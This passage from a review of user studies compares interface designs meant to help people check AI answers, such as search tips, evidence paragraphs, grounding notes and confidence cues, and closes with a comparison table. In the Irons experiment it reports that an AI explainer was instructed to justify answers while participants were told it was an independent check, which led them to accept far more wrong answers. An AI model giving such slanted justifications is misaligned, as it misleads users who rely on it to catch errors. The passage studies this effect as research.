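In *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), the team also tested a less demanding design, which put short tips beside ordinary search results with no AI summary. For example, if someone opened nothing within 20 seconds of their first search, a tip explained why it helps to read the full page. Among 170 people, the tips raised the average number of results viewed from 1.30 to 2.64 and the average number of searches from 1.12 to 1.96. This extra checking did not improve overall accuracy, which was 73.2% without the tips and 73.0% with them. The researchers report gains on the harder questions and losses on the easiest, but each question had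 only about 14 people per group.

### Bringing the evidence to the user

A system can save people some of this work by finding the relevant evidence. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles, and one group saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer. The acceptance rates below are estimates from the published averages, and the times cover only correct judgements.

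| Help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The paragraphs saved 13 seconds and did not make people accept more wrong answers. People did reject more right answers, perhaps because the sentence they needed was elsewhere in the article. When the answers were lists or summaries, people were clearly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation, and their accuracy with the paragraphs fell in between.

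The explanation may have done unusually badly because of how the researchers introduced it. They told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent check. But the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although its explanation sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong anyway.

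Where a product puts its sources also affects how people use them. *Seeing to Think?* had 372 people write short essays with an AI search tool. A sidebar with source cards beside the matching sentences drew about 33 mouse-overs per person, compared with five when the cards were in a collapsed list. When there were few citations, essays written with the sidebar scored lower for critical thinking than those written with the collapsed list, but they scored higher at around 18 citations. A language model scored the essays, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone caught a wrong answer.

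#### Telling people when an answer lacks support

A system could also state how well an answer is *grounded*, meaning how far its claims can be traced to a source. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the weaker one covered a single aspect of the topic or came only from the model's training. People chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with added explanations.

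The three kinds of explanation were a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, and a note on whether the answer covered the topic broadly. People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one 69 times, including 27 after seeing the statement-by-statement links.

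The change is large, but the test conditions were very favourable. The explanations were always truthful, and some included an explicit statement that an answer had "no traceable origin", similar to the bias alerts that named the favoured candidate. Asking the same question twice may also have prompted people to change their reply, as in the voting experiments. Six of the 21 participants did all five sets of tasks, so they supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

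Even with this help, people did not favour the better answer 45% of the time. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some said that sources don't matter for subjective questions. The experiment measured only trust, not whether people acted on the better answer.

### How the designs compare

Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the approaches that helped, while showing the AI's uncertainty and several common kinds of explanation made no difference. The review counts studies without combining their effect sizes, so a small experiment carries as much weight as a large one.

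A design can also increase appropriate reliance on AI advice without helping people spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several types of data, people who saw only the overall advice relied on it appropriately 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation and separate advice from each type of data did so 66.9% of the time. They did better because they followed the advice more often, but they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice more than twice as often as incorrect advice. Judging from these figures, the AI was right about 75% of the time, so accepting all its advice would have produced a higher rate of appropriate reliance than any version of the display did.

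The table lists the designs, including three from earlier experiments. The rows aren't a ranking, because the tasks, error rates and comparison groups differ. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance, and "est." marks an estimate from published averages.

| Design and what it changed | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Cost to users | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
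| Cognitive forcing: answer first, wait or ask (Buçinca and colleagues) | Followed 48% of the time, down from 64%, on the first choice; 26%, down from 30%*, on the full decision | First choice correct 67% of the time, down from 72% (est.) | Up to 30 seconds per answer; seemed more complex | Moderate: 199 people, one low-stakes task |
| Highlighted route: made checking quicker (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fewer accepted in large mazes; no clear change in smaller ones | Not reported separately; overall accuracy rose in large mazes | Little | Good for mazes: preregistered and repeated; untested on ordinary questions |
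| Copilot: coached people beside a wrong AI summary (Bink and colleagues) | 52% reached the right answer, up from 43%* | Not tested | About 3 minutes of chat; frustrated some people | Preregistered, 261 people, but too few to settle a modest effect |
| Search tips: prompted more searching (Bink and colleagues) | No AI answers; overall accuracy unchanged at 73% | No AI answers | Twice as many results to view | Preregistered, 170 people |
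| Notes on sources, grounding and coverage (Łajewska and Balog) | Better of two answers trusted more in 165 of 300 cases, up from 84 | Not measured separately | Extra reading | Weak: 21 people, trust only |
| Three paragraphs in place of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 19% accepted, down from 26% (est.) | 84% accepted, down from 91% (est.) | Saved 13 seconds | Moderate: 54 people per group |
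| AI explanation in place of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 60% accepted, up from 26% (est.) | 98% accepted, up from 91% (est.) | Saved 20 seconds | Moderate: large effect, but misleading instructions |
| Clickable sources on a bare answer (the Theta experiment) | 68% accepted, down from 78% | 73% accepted, up from 67%* | About a minute more when people opened one | Good: preregistered, 308 people, unusually hard questions |
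| Red for low-confidence numbers (the car experiment) | 53% chose the right car, up from 26% | No clear harm on easier tasks | Nearly one extra query | Moderate: 120 people; a second query usually fixed the error |
| "I'm not sure, but" (the medical question experiment) | 8 points more rejected | 3 points more rejected | Less keen to use the system again | Moderate: 404 people, exploratory comparison |
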